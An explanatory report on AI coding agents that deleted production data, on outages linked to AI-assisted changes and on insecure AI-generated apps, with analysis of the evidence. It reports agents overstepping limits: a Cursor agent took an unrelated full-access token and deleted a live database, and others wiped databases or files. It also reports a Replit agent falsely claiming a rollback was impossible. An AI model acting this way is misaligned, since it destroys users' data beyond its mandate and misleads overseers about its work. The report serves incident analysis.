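PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in an X post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before anyone had recovered the data.

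The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, roughly a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. This required an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give Railway instructions, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also be used to delete volumes.

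The agent sent Railway a single request with the ID of the volume that held the production database, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on the volume, so the newest copy he could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment service kept billing them.

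Railway recovered the data, and Crane had announced the recovery on X by April 27, in a message that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether recovery was possible. Most of the disruption therefore came from the delay before the right person at Railway took up the case.

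### Whose credential it was

Abdelwahab gave Railway's version of events a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree on most of what happened but differ on the token and the backups.

| | Crane, before the recovery | Abdelwahab, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the token | A file unrelated to the task | The user's machine |
| What the token allowed | Everything, like every Railway token | Everything in the account, though narrower tokens existed |
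| How Railway handled the request | Deleted the volume at once | Deleted it at once, although the website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion |
| Backups | Gone with the volume | Off-site copies remained, but the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| Data | Three months missing | All recovered |

In both accounts, the token belonged to PocketOS and the agent found it on its own. Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions, which is misleading if it implies that someone gave the agent the token for this task. Later retellings added clear errors. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service, which neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions, and Leib describes Cursor as Railway's product.

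Crane and Abdelwahab disagree mainly about why the token was so powerful. Crane wrote that users couldn't limit a Railway token by operation, environment (such as staging or production) or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and says users can restrict a project token to a single environment. He admits that Railway's set-up process didn't make it obvious which token to choose.

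If those options existed in April, Crane was wrong about environments. He may still have been right about operations, because the three kinds of token differ in where they work, not in what they allow. PocketOS presumably needed the token to manage its live web domains, so even the narrowest kind might have covered production and let the agent delete the live volume. Abdelwahab also mentions a fourth method with finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

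Crane also argued that Railway should have asked for a confirmation that an agent could not supply. O'Reilly's *When an agent deletes the production database* disagrees, arguing that programs use an API so that nobody has to click "yes". A company that wants a person to approve each deletion has to build that step itself. Railway now waits 48 hours before completing any deletion requested through the API, as it already did for deletions on its website, so automated scripts still work and customers have time to object.

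The O'Reilly commentary describes the incident mainly as an ordinary security weakness. PocketOS kept a token with broad permissions and no expiry date in a file on a computer. A person could have misused it too, but would have worked more slowly and might have noticed the mistake halfway through. The commentary adds that giving an agent a weaker token does not fully solve the problem, because this agent went looking for a stronger one. The commentator had recently seen the same thing happen at a client's company.

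PocketOS was also lucky that its agent deleted an entire volume, because Railway keeps snapshots for that kind of event. The same safeguard might not have helped if the agent had logged in to the database and emptied its tables. Another Railway customer, who had lost data to a command run inside a database, asked for the same recovery in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply explained that the two situations were very different.

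### Why the agent's "confession" explains little

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its own safety rules. Crane called this reply "the agent on the record, in writing", and it became the most widely quoted part of the story.

A language model composes such an answer from the text it has been given, which in this case probably included the safety rules, a log of the agent's actions and Crane's question. Anyone with the same material, including a different model that had played no part in the deletion, could write a convincing confession. The agent could therefore quote its rules perfectly afterwards even if they had not influenced its actions. O'Reilly's commentator also wrote that the explanation showed reasoning that had not been evident during the operation.

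At least three explanations fit the known events. The agent may have assumed, as it said, that the volume belonged only to staging. It may have treated deletion as a normal way to reset a test system and never considered production. Or it may have given the safety rules too little weight after many other steps. All three would leave much the same log, and the agent might well give the same apology in each case.

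A better way to find the cause would be to recreate the situation with fake data and run the agent many times, changing one detail at a time, but Crane's account includes no such test. If the agent deleted the volume far less often when the volume's name included "production", for example, that would support the first explanation.

ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane shared his screen, also warns against mistaking a fluent explanation for the real reason. The interviewer asked Crane whether the confession came from the original session or from a new one he had asked to interpret the events, but the article doesn't print his answer. A model in a new session would have only what Crane showed it about the deletion, while the model in the original session would at least have its earlier messages, though these may not show why it deleted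 the volume either.

The confession also overstates which rules the agent broke. The safety rule it quotes forbids destructive Git commands, such as those that overwrite a project's history, unless the user asks for them. The agent sensibly reasoned afterwards that deleting a volume was far worse than anything the rule listed, but the rule as quoted doesn't cover databases. ServiceNow describes a broader ban on destructive commands in Crane's project rules, which the agent may have broken.

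Some statements in a confession are still useful because people can check them. The session log should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or asked anyone for permission before the deletion, but nobody can use it to check the claim that the agent "guessed". Even claims that sound purely factual need checking, since the Replit agent falsely stated that a rollback was impossible.

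### Deletions without a search for credentials

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website that compares software tools. According to the Russian news article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own, so it did not need to search for a credential.

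The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. The command compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma may need a "shadow database", a disposable copy that it empties and rebuilds from the project's recorded changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from recorded changes that were out of date.

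All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools. Two tables disappeared because the old records had never included them. The developer restored part of the data from backups and other sources, and had to rebuild some of the site.

The command's name sounds like a harmless comparison, so a person approving commands one by one could easily have let it through. A filter that looked for words such as "delete" or "drop" would also have missed it. After a few minutes, the agent stopped to check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The message was valuable as a warning, but an agent's admission of blame is weak evidence of why it made a mistake.

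In a case from September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The case reportedly involved no database or online service. The developer later removed the post, and the story remains an allegation.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which relies on TechRadar's report, gives the supposed cause. The agent was repairing software that analyses past stock option prices, and one of its jobs was to rebuild a test environment. The test folders contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. Removing a junction leaves those files alone, but a program that mistakes it for an ordinary folder will delete them.

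The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer could not recover the files' history. Git stores every committed version of a project, but a repository on the same computer can be damaged by the same accident. Commenters on Reddit criticised the developer for not keeping a copy elsewhere.

### What Cyera's 188 cases can show

Cyera, a data-security company, has compiled the largest collection of such incidents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 344 verified cases relevant to businesses between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of them, an AI system caused harm without any attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious.

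The collection includes only publicly reported cases. The researchers gathered 7,246 records from incident databases, the security press, AI-safety research and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand.

Agents deleted data or code in 65 incidents, the largest category of damage in the collection. Most of these involved coding agents working without a required confirmation step. In one report, a user wrote that Claude Code had deleted much of a computer's main drive while running unsupervised for about 40 minutes. The collection also includes an Amazon outage linked to the company's Kiro coding agent, and it extends well beyond software development to cases such as robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers.

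The article's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 rather than 188 or 344, and the article doesn't explain the difference. Halamish and Tokarev also write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Crane and Railway had both announced a full recovery a month earlier. This mistake about a famous case raises doubts about how thoroughly the researchers could check hundreds of obscure ones, though it doesn't invalidate the collection.

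The collection can't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody counted the tasks they completed without trouble. The 65 deletions would mean one in about 15,000 tasks if agents had carried out a million, or one in about 15 million if they had carried out a billion. The 344 verified cases are 4.7% of the 7,246 records, but that is the share of incident reports that met Cyera's criteria, not a failure rate.

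The number of deletions is uncertain too. Cyera acknowledges in the current version of *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that its cases lean toward public and dramatic ones and that it has almost certainly undercounted failures that leave no trace. A company that restores a table from last night's backup has little reason to announce it. But some public reports may be exaggerated or wrong about the cause, and reviewers who have only a user's post can't always tell.

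For the same reasons, the collection is poor evidence of whether agents are becoming more dangerous. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents in companies, and heavier use alone could cause it even if each task were no riskier. Publicity can also increase reports, since a developer who has read about one deleted database may be more likely to post about another.

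Meta could calculate failure rates for its automated reviewer because it knew how many changes the system had merged. A company that makes a coding agent could estimate a similar rate for deletions by randomly sampling sessions from its logs and counting those in which the agent deleted data the user wanted to keep.

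## Outages after AI-assisted changes and how to establish their cause

When a coding agent deletes a database, its log usually shows the command. The cause of an outage at a large company is harder to establish, because thousands of changes may have reached the system in the weeks before it failed, and outsiders see only what the company publishes. Press reports and commentators have linked AI to outages at Amazon, Microsoft, several banks and the US aviation authority. The evidence is fairly good for one small outage at Amazon, in which an agent deleted part of a live system, but much weaker for the large outages.

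### Four things "AI caused it" can mean

Suppose the online shop's checkout stops working one afternoon, and a newspaper reports that AI was to blame. That could mean any of the following:

| What AI did | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote faulty code | An AI tool wrote a line that crashes the checkout when a gift card covers the whole order | The faulty line, a record that an AI tool wrote it, and a test in which correcting the line stops the crash |
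| Carried out a faulty operation | An agent deleted a live server while trying to free up space | A log of the agent's commands that matches the time and place of the failure |
| Gave wrong advice | An engineer asked a chatbot how to clear a queue of payments and followed its mistaken instructions | The saved conversation and a record of what the engineer did next |
| Raised the number or speed of changes | The team released eight times as many changes and tested each one less | Failure rates before and after, and signs that the team would normally have caught the fault |

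An outage usually requires several conditions at once. An investigator can test each condition by asking whether the outage would have happened without it. If an agent deletes a live server, for example, the server would have survived if the agent hadn't issued the command or if it had lacked permission to delete the server. A company can therefore truthfully attribute the outage to "AI error" or "human error" while leaving out the other cause.

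Reverting a change is a good way to find out whether it caused the failure, but it doesn't show whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. To establish that, the team needs a record of authorship, such as an agent's signature on the commit or the logs that Google's editing tools keep.

A rise in the number of changes is the hardest cause to establish because investigators can't detect it from a single outage. If a team makes 50 changes a month and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage that month is about 5%. With 400 changes of the same quality, it is about 33%. Anyone who investigated one of the extra outages would find an ordinary mistake, perhaps made by a person, and no evidence that AI contributed.

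### Amazon's cost-reporting outage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent Kiro fix a problem in a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting outage lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the company had already had at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

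Amazon replied on its website that the event was brief and extremely limited. It affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls", which it called user error, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The newspaper's sources had also described a second incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". That denial doesn't rule out an incident that did not affect AWS, so the public statements don't establish whether a second incident happened.

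The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The newspaper reported that an agent carried out a destructive operation, and Amazon said the agent had access that it shouldn't have had. Both seem to have been necessary, as at PocketOS. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon suggested that code written by Kiro was at fault.

Amazon also told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence". Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made the same mistake, an AI agent made this one. Whether AI's involvement was a coincidence depends on how often engineers with the same access would have deleted a live environment to solve the same problem, which Amazon's statement does not address. The less often they would have done so, the more the agent raised the likelihood of the outage.

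Amazon's remedies don't settle the question either. The company now requires a second person to review access to production, which would help prevent mistakes by people as well as by AI agents.

Even if each agent is as careful as an engineer, heavier use creates more chances for mistakes. Amazon's leadership set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Engadget also mentions a far more disruptive 15-hour AWS outage two months before the 13-hour one, which affected Snapchat, Venmo and other services. Amazon blamed it on a bug in its automation software.

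### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026, Amazon's retail business had a series of outages. Press reports quoted an internal note that mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" and said that senior engineers would now have to sign off on such changes. Amazon replied on its website that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that none had involved AI-written code. It also disputed the reported sign-off requirement.

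The internal note and Amazon's reply can both be accurate because "Gen-AI assisted" is a broad phrase. It covers a programmer who merges a thousand lines from an agent and one who asks a chatbot which setting to change, then edits it by hand. The second change contains no AI-written code. If Amazon is right, AI must have contributed to the one remaining incident through a faulty operation, wrong advice or pressure to move faster.

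An outsider can't check this without the record of each incident. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to play down their role. But the note may have been a warning about a general risk rather than the result of an investigation.

A sign-off rule would be weak evidence of cause even if Amazon had confirmed it, because managers often add a precaution after a failure before they know exactly what went wrong. It would also add to the work of senior engineers, who are already short of time for review.

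### Microsoft's 24-hour outage

The largest group of disputed cases began on November 12, 2026, when Microsoft's Exchange Online failed and many companies lost access to their e-mail. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. It also affected Teams, SharePoint, the Copilot assistant and many other services.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, attributes the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that made servers stop responding under increased load. The defect existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, so ordinary Windows computers didn't have it. Three conditions together triggered it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak.

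An example with made-up numbers shows why such a defect can stay hidden. Ten servers share 1,000 requests a second, and the defect freezes any server that receives more than 150. Normally each gets 100. Maintenance removes two servers, so the other eight get 125 each. The Teams traffic adds 100 requests, raising the load to about 138 per server, and the daily peak adds another 150, raising it to about 156. If any one of these three conditions were absent, every server would stay below 150. Once one server freezes, the other seven take on its share and receive about 179 each, so they freeze too.

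At Microsoft, more than 80% of the servers became unresponsive, according to *Microsoft reveals hidden bug behind global Outlook and Microsoft 365 outage* (Price, 2026). Restarting them was difficult because, as a commentator named Goodwins told Al Jazeera, servers coming back online are immediately swamped by traffic from the others and fail again. Microsoft said it restored the service gradually and checked stability at each stage.

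Microsoft's explanation changed over eight days. Tsai (2026) collected the early statements in *Microsoft Outage*. On November 13, the company blamed an issue from an earlier network upgrade that had surfaced after a recent network change, and said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Two days later, its preliminary report traced the defect to a July 2026 update that had looked fine at the time. The final report added the three conditions.

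Microsoft therefore ruled out AI before it had publicly identified the July update, though it may already have known more than it had published. Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) repeats the denial alongside the July defect. The denial clearly excludes a faulty operation carried out by an AI agent in November, but it is less clear whether Microsoft also checked if an AI tool had helped write the July update. Surveys put AI's share of new code at roughly a third to a half, so it would not be surprising if an AI tool had helped. But that share is only a starting estimate for any code from 2026, and it isn't evidence about this update.

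The cause of the outage is also a separate question from why it lasted so long. According to Reuters, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats while they struggled to agree on what was happening. Internal memos described scattered diagnostic data and slow deployment of fixes around the world. Goodwins blamed the departure of experienced engineers, which he said had left the company with less knowledge of how its systems work. His explanation is close to Naur's argument about programs whose makers have left. The engineers' confusion is consistent with that explanation, but it would also be consistent with an outage too large for anyone to follow in full.

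Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* that Microsoft now wants to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour, partly by using more AI agents to help engineers diagnose them. That could shorten outages, but an engineer under pressure may also act on an agent's wrong diagnosis.

### The ground stop in US aviation

On November 13, while Microsoft was still recovering, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States. The network that carries radar data and radio communications had become unstable at 17 of its 22 centres for high-altitude traffic. Departures stopped at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according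 to *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (CNA, 2026).

L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct traffic through a network. It said a recent switch from copper wire to fibre on one circuit had made the problem worse, and that a flood of messages had then overwhelmed the network. The FAA traced the flood to a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing new equipment from HPE. The equipment tried to connect about 1,000 times every four to five seconds.

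The parties disagree about who was at fault. According to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026), HPE said its device did exactly what L3Harris had configured it to do. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on December 1 that a bad installation and a bad configuration had exposed a design flaw that nobody had noticed until three elements combined. The FAA had installed 68 similar devices without trouble. Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) adds a faulty fibre line at El Dorado to the causes Bedford described.

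The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators the next day that poor monitoring had also contributed. He criticised L3Harris for not watching the network closely enough during the upgrade and said the FAA needed to improve its monitoring too. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* describes his testimony as an account of what investigators had found so far. L3Harris had asked a router manufacturer for a software change but had not yet said that it had received one.

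None of these explanations involves AI. A much older kind of technical debt probably did contribute. Bedford says the FAA spends a billion dollars a year maintaining a network from the 1980s, which is a good example of interest on that debt. The outage happened during the work to replace that network. He also compared the outage with one in 2010, long before anyone used AI coding tools.

### Rushed patches at banks and the NSA

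In the following week, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all had outages, and the classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) failed on November 17. There is some evidence that AI contributed indirectly. AI models have found thousands of security flaws in existing software, and organisations have hurried to install patches (updates that fix them) before attackers find the same flaws.

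Bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed patches had temporarily overwhelmed their systems, according to a Washington Sun report based on three unnamed people. Stanciuc, who summarises the report in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026), notes that her publication had not verified it. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). The two accounts may not be independent, since Warner's office could have learned about the patches from the same conversations.

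Patching has increased. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. One update can fix many flaws, so the number of changes a bank has to install may not have risen eightfold. But even a smaller rise would probably mean more failures, especially if the bank also has less time to test each patch.

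*Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outages to patching on a "much larger scale". Other administration officials said the outages were not connected. Both can be right if many organisations faced the same pressure and each made its own mistake. However, Clayton's explanation fits some cases badly. The FAA's trouble started with a hardware installation. Microsoft's account involves maintenance, moved traffic and a defect from a July update, and of these only the update could have been a rushed security patch.

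For the banks, the public evidence does not yet show which patches were involved, who wrote them, how much they had been tested or which systems failed. If engineers or suppliers wrote the patches, AI only increased the number and urgency of the changes. If an AI tool wrote a faulty patch, the case is one of AI-written code. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, suggested to Forlini that the person approving a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects, which would make it a case of bad advice from AI.

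The outages also have to be weighed against the attacks that the patches prevented. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as organisations work through the flaws. A bank that installs patches more slowly may have fewer outages but more break-ins, so counting outages isn't enough to judge whether it chose the right speed.

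### The claim that AI-written code was to blame

Some commentators blame AI more directly. In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (Allen, 2026), an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School argues that enthusiasm for AI links the November outages. In his view, executives make bad decisions because they expect too much of AI, officials have weakened the government's security, and programmers are becoming less sharp. He admits to approving code he should have reviewed more thoroughly.

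All of this could make outages more common, and the evidence on silent approvals gives some support to his point about reviewing. But a general decline in care would not show which change broke a particular system. To link that decline to the Microsoft outage, someone would have to show that an AI tool wrote the July update, or that a reviewer who relied on AI missed the defect. At the FAA, the known causes explain most of what happened without AI-written code.

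As of early December 2026, AI-written code does not appear to be the confirmed cause of any large public outage. It is the confirmed cause of small failures, such as the one in librealsense, where Copilot used an undefined constant. The same kind of mistake could take down a much larger service if it got past the tests.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Many companies don't record which lines an AI tool wrote, and a programmer may have rewritten half of a suggestion before submitting it. A company that finds AI-written code behind an outage has little reason to say so publicly, particularly if it sells AI tools. Engineers also usually write incident reports to explain what failed and how to prevent it, and they can often do that without knowing whether a person or an AI tool wrote the faulty line.

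### The survey in which four in five reported incidents

A survey from Undo, a company that makes debugging tools, seems to contradict this. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of respondents said that in the previous six months their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools. The 300 respondents, surveyed in July and August 2026, were senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop critical software with complex code.

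The finding covers incidents "linked to" the use of AI tools, which is a broader category than the outages caused by AI code in the headline. An engineering leader could reasonably have answered yes if AI wrote the faulty line, an agent ran the wrong command, someone followed bad advice from an AI tool, or the team was releasing too much too quickly. Some may have said yes only because a programmer on the team was using an AI tool that week. The incident could also have been either a brief slowdown or a long outage.

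The figure would be high even if AI tools had no effect on reliability. Suppose every company has ten production incidents in six months and uses AI tools in 15% of its changes. If AI-assisted changes fail as often as others, each incident has a 15% chance of involving one. The chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. A company with more incidents would be even more likely to answer yes. The survey could have avoided this problem by asking how many incidents followed AI-assisted changes, how many followed other changes, and what share of all changes were AI-assisted.

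Senior leaders were also giving their own view of the cause, and they may know about incidents mainly from summaries. After a year of news about AI failures, they may remember an incident that involved AI more easily than one that didn't. Undo has an interest in the result, since companies that struggle to debug AI-written code are potential customers. This is a reason to look closely at what the company chose to ask and whom it asked, though it doesn't make the answers false.

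Some of the survey's other answers are more useful because they describe how people work. The leaders estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% said release cycles were no faster than before AI. These are still estimates, and the survey has no comparable figures from before the tools were introduced, but they are consistent with the studies in which large increases in code output led to small increases in releases.

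In the same survey, 93% of the leaders said an AI hallucination (a confident but false answer) had led their organisation to misdiagnose the root cause of an issue. This weakens the headline figure. If misdiagnosis is that widespread, some incidents that leaders attributed to AI coding tools probably had another cause, and some they attributed to something else may have been caused by AI.

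## Generated code that exposed data or lost money

Data leaks and financial losses are often easier to trace than outages, because investigators can repeat the request that released the data or find the line that set a wrong price. Several public cases involve software that AI tools wrote, including websites built with Lovable, the social network Moltbook and a price feed at the lending service Moonwell. In tests based on past security flaws, the best coding agent of September 2026 produced a working feature about 87% of the time, but a working and secure one only about 37% of the time. These results don't show whether AI code is less secure than human code, because there is no fair comparison with programmers on the same tasks.

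### What a request leaves out

A program can do everything its maker asked for and still be unsafe. People who ask for a program usually describe what its users should be able to do, but rarely mention what everyone else must be prevented from doing, and security depends largely on those restrictions.

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an AI tool for a page where customers can see their orders. The finished page works like this:

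1. Customer 17 logs in and opens the page.
2. The customer's browser asks the shop's database for the orders of customer 17. The request includes a key that identifies the shop.
3. The database returns the orders, and the page displays them.

Anyone who inspects the page can find the public key. This is harmless if the database has access rules, known as row-level security, that limit what each user can read. For example, a rule can let customers read only the rows with their own customer number. Without these rules, the database answers every request that includes the key.

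| Who sends the request | Orders requested | Answer with the rule | Answer without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 17 | Their own | Their own | Their own |
| Customer 17 | Everyone's | Their own | Everyone's |
| A stranger who has not logged in | Everyone's | None | Everyone's |

The owner will probably try only the first request, which gives the same answer whether or not the rule exists. The missing rule becomes noticeable only when somebody tries something the shop should refuse. Agents can also neglect such tests. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents with insecure solutions were less likely to plan or test for security requirements that the task left unstated.

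In a safer design, the browser sends its request to the shop's own server instead of querying the database directly, and the server checks who the customer is and returns only that customer's orders. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who recommends this design and thinks people very rarely set up direct access correctly.

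### Databases that answered anyone

In March 2025, Matt Palmer found missing access rules at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. By changing one request, he could read the e-mail addresses of about 500 users. The next day he and a colleague scanned 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) reports that 170 of them (10.3%) had inadequate access rules. The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services.

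Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, but others could check his finding. In April, an engineer who wasn't involved in the scan posted that he had extracted home addresses, personal debts and keys from several showcased sites in 47 minutes. The scan covered only home pages, so it may have missed faults behind a login, and it can't show how many people had copied the data.

Lovable then added a security scan, which checked whether a database had access rules but not whether they were correct. When Palmer returned to Linkable in May, the rules seemed to work for logged-in users, but a request without login details bypassed them. He could also add a record marking a payment as made. In February 2026, an investigator found an education app hosted on Lovable with its login check reversed, so it admitted strangers and blocked users who had logged in. The app exposed 18,697 user records, according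 to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

Lovable generates sites from plain-language requests, so AI very probably wrote most of their code. Responsibility for the missing rules is harder to assign, because each site's owner connected it to a database at a separate company, Supabase. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, marks the flaw as disputed because Lovable says customers are responsible for protecting their own data. Lovable had told customers that their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it suggested a human security review for sensitive data. Palmer's scan doesn't show how many owners arranged a review, and many could not have done one themselves.

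Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and chat, had the same fault in early 2026. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a Supabase database that let anyone read and change everything in it, including private messages, 35,000 e-mail addresses and 1.5 million tokens that identified agents. Okta's *Agents run amok* explains that an attacker could have used one of these tokens to post as somebody else's agent. The number of tokens overstates the size of the leak, because Wiz counted only about 17,000 people behind the agents. Moltbook reportedly secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

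According to CPO Magazine, Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, wrote on X that he had not written one line of the code himself. This is unusually direct evidence of AI authorship, but it does not show whether he or anyone else read the code before the launch.

Some apps expose data because of a publishing setting, however good their code is. The security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Some of the tools made new apps public by default.

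Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to check the claim, and Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Axios itself confirmed several exposures, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, but the figure of 5,000 comes from Red Access's own count.

### A missing multiplication at Moonwell

Moonwell lets people borrow cryptocurrency if they deposit other cryptocurrency as security. It needs current prices to tell whether each deposit still covers the loan. One of the currencies it accepts is cbETH, a token worth slightly more than one unit of the cryptocurrency ether. Two numbers give its price:

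dollars per cbETH = ether per cbETH × dollars per ether

In February 2026, Moonwell switched to a price feed that left out the dollar price of ether. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, so the service valued it at $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200. Loans secured by cbETH then appeared to have almost no collateral. Lending services like Moonwell let outsiders repay such loans and take the collateral in return, and automated traders did so at the wrong price. Rekt News' *Moonwell* (2026) reports that they seized 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, in four minutes. Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million in debt that the remaining collateral did not cover.

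Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that a core contributor submitted the faulty change as a pull request with Claude Opus 4.6 listed as co-author. That credit doesn't establish whether the model or the contributor wrote the formula. *$1.78M Gone in 4 Minutes*, a blog post by a developer named He, reports that Copilot reviewed the change, people approved it, and 99.1% of the votes in Moonwell's governance system were in favour.

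Unlike a missing access rule, this mistake made the code fail at its main job, and anyone who compared its output with the market price would have noticed. Moonwell had also lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025, when it mispriced another currency. The auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism, saying that even senior developers could have made the same error, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. The repeated pricing failures suggest that Moonwell lacked a reliable way to reject implausible prices, whoever wrote the code.

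### How often working code is also secure

Individual cases can't show how often AI tools write insecure code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 realistic tasks. Each task is based on a feature in an open-source Python project that programmers first wrote insecurely and later repaired. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. They then tested whether the new code worked and, with separate tests based on the human repair, whether it was secure.

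SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced the most working solutions, succeeding on 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure. One of the insecure solutions was a password check for Django, a framework for building websites. It accepted and rejected the right passwords but left out a step that keeps the response time constant. An attacker could have used the difference in timing to work out which usernames existed.

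Telling the agent which type of flaw to avoid raised the share of tasks it completed securely to only 15.1%. That is about six more tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, tests newer agents on an extended version of the benchmark. The table combines the June 2026 standings in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with two results from September.

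| Agent and model | Tested | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
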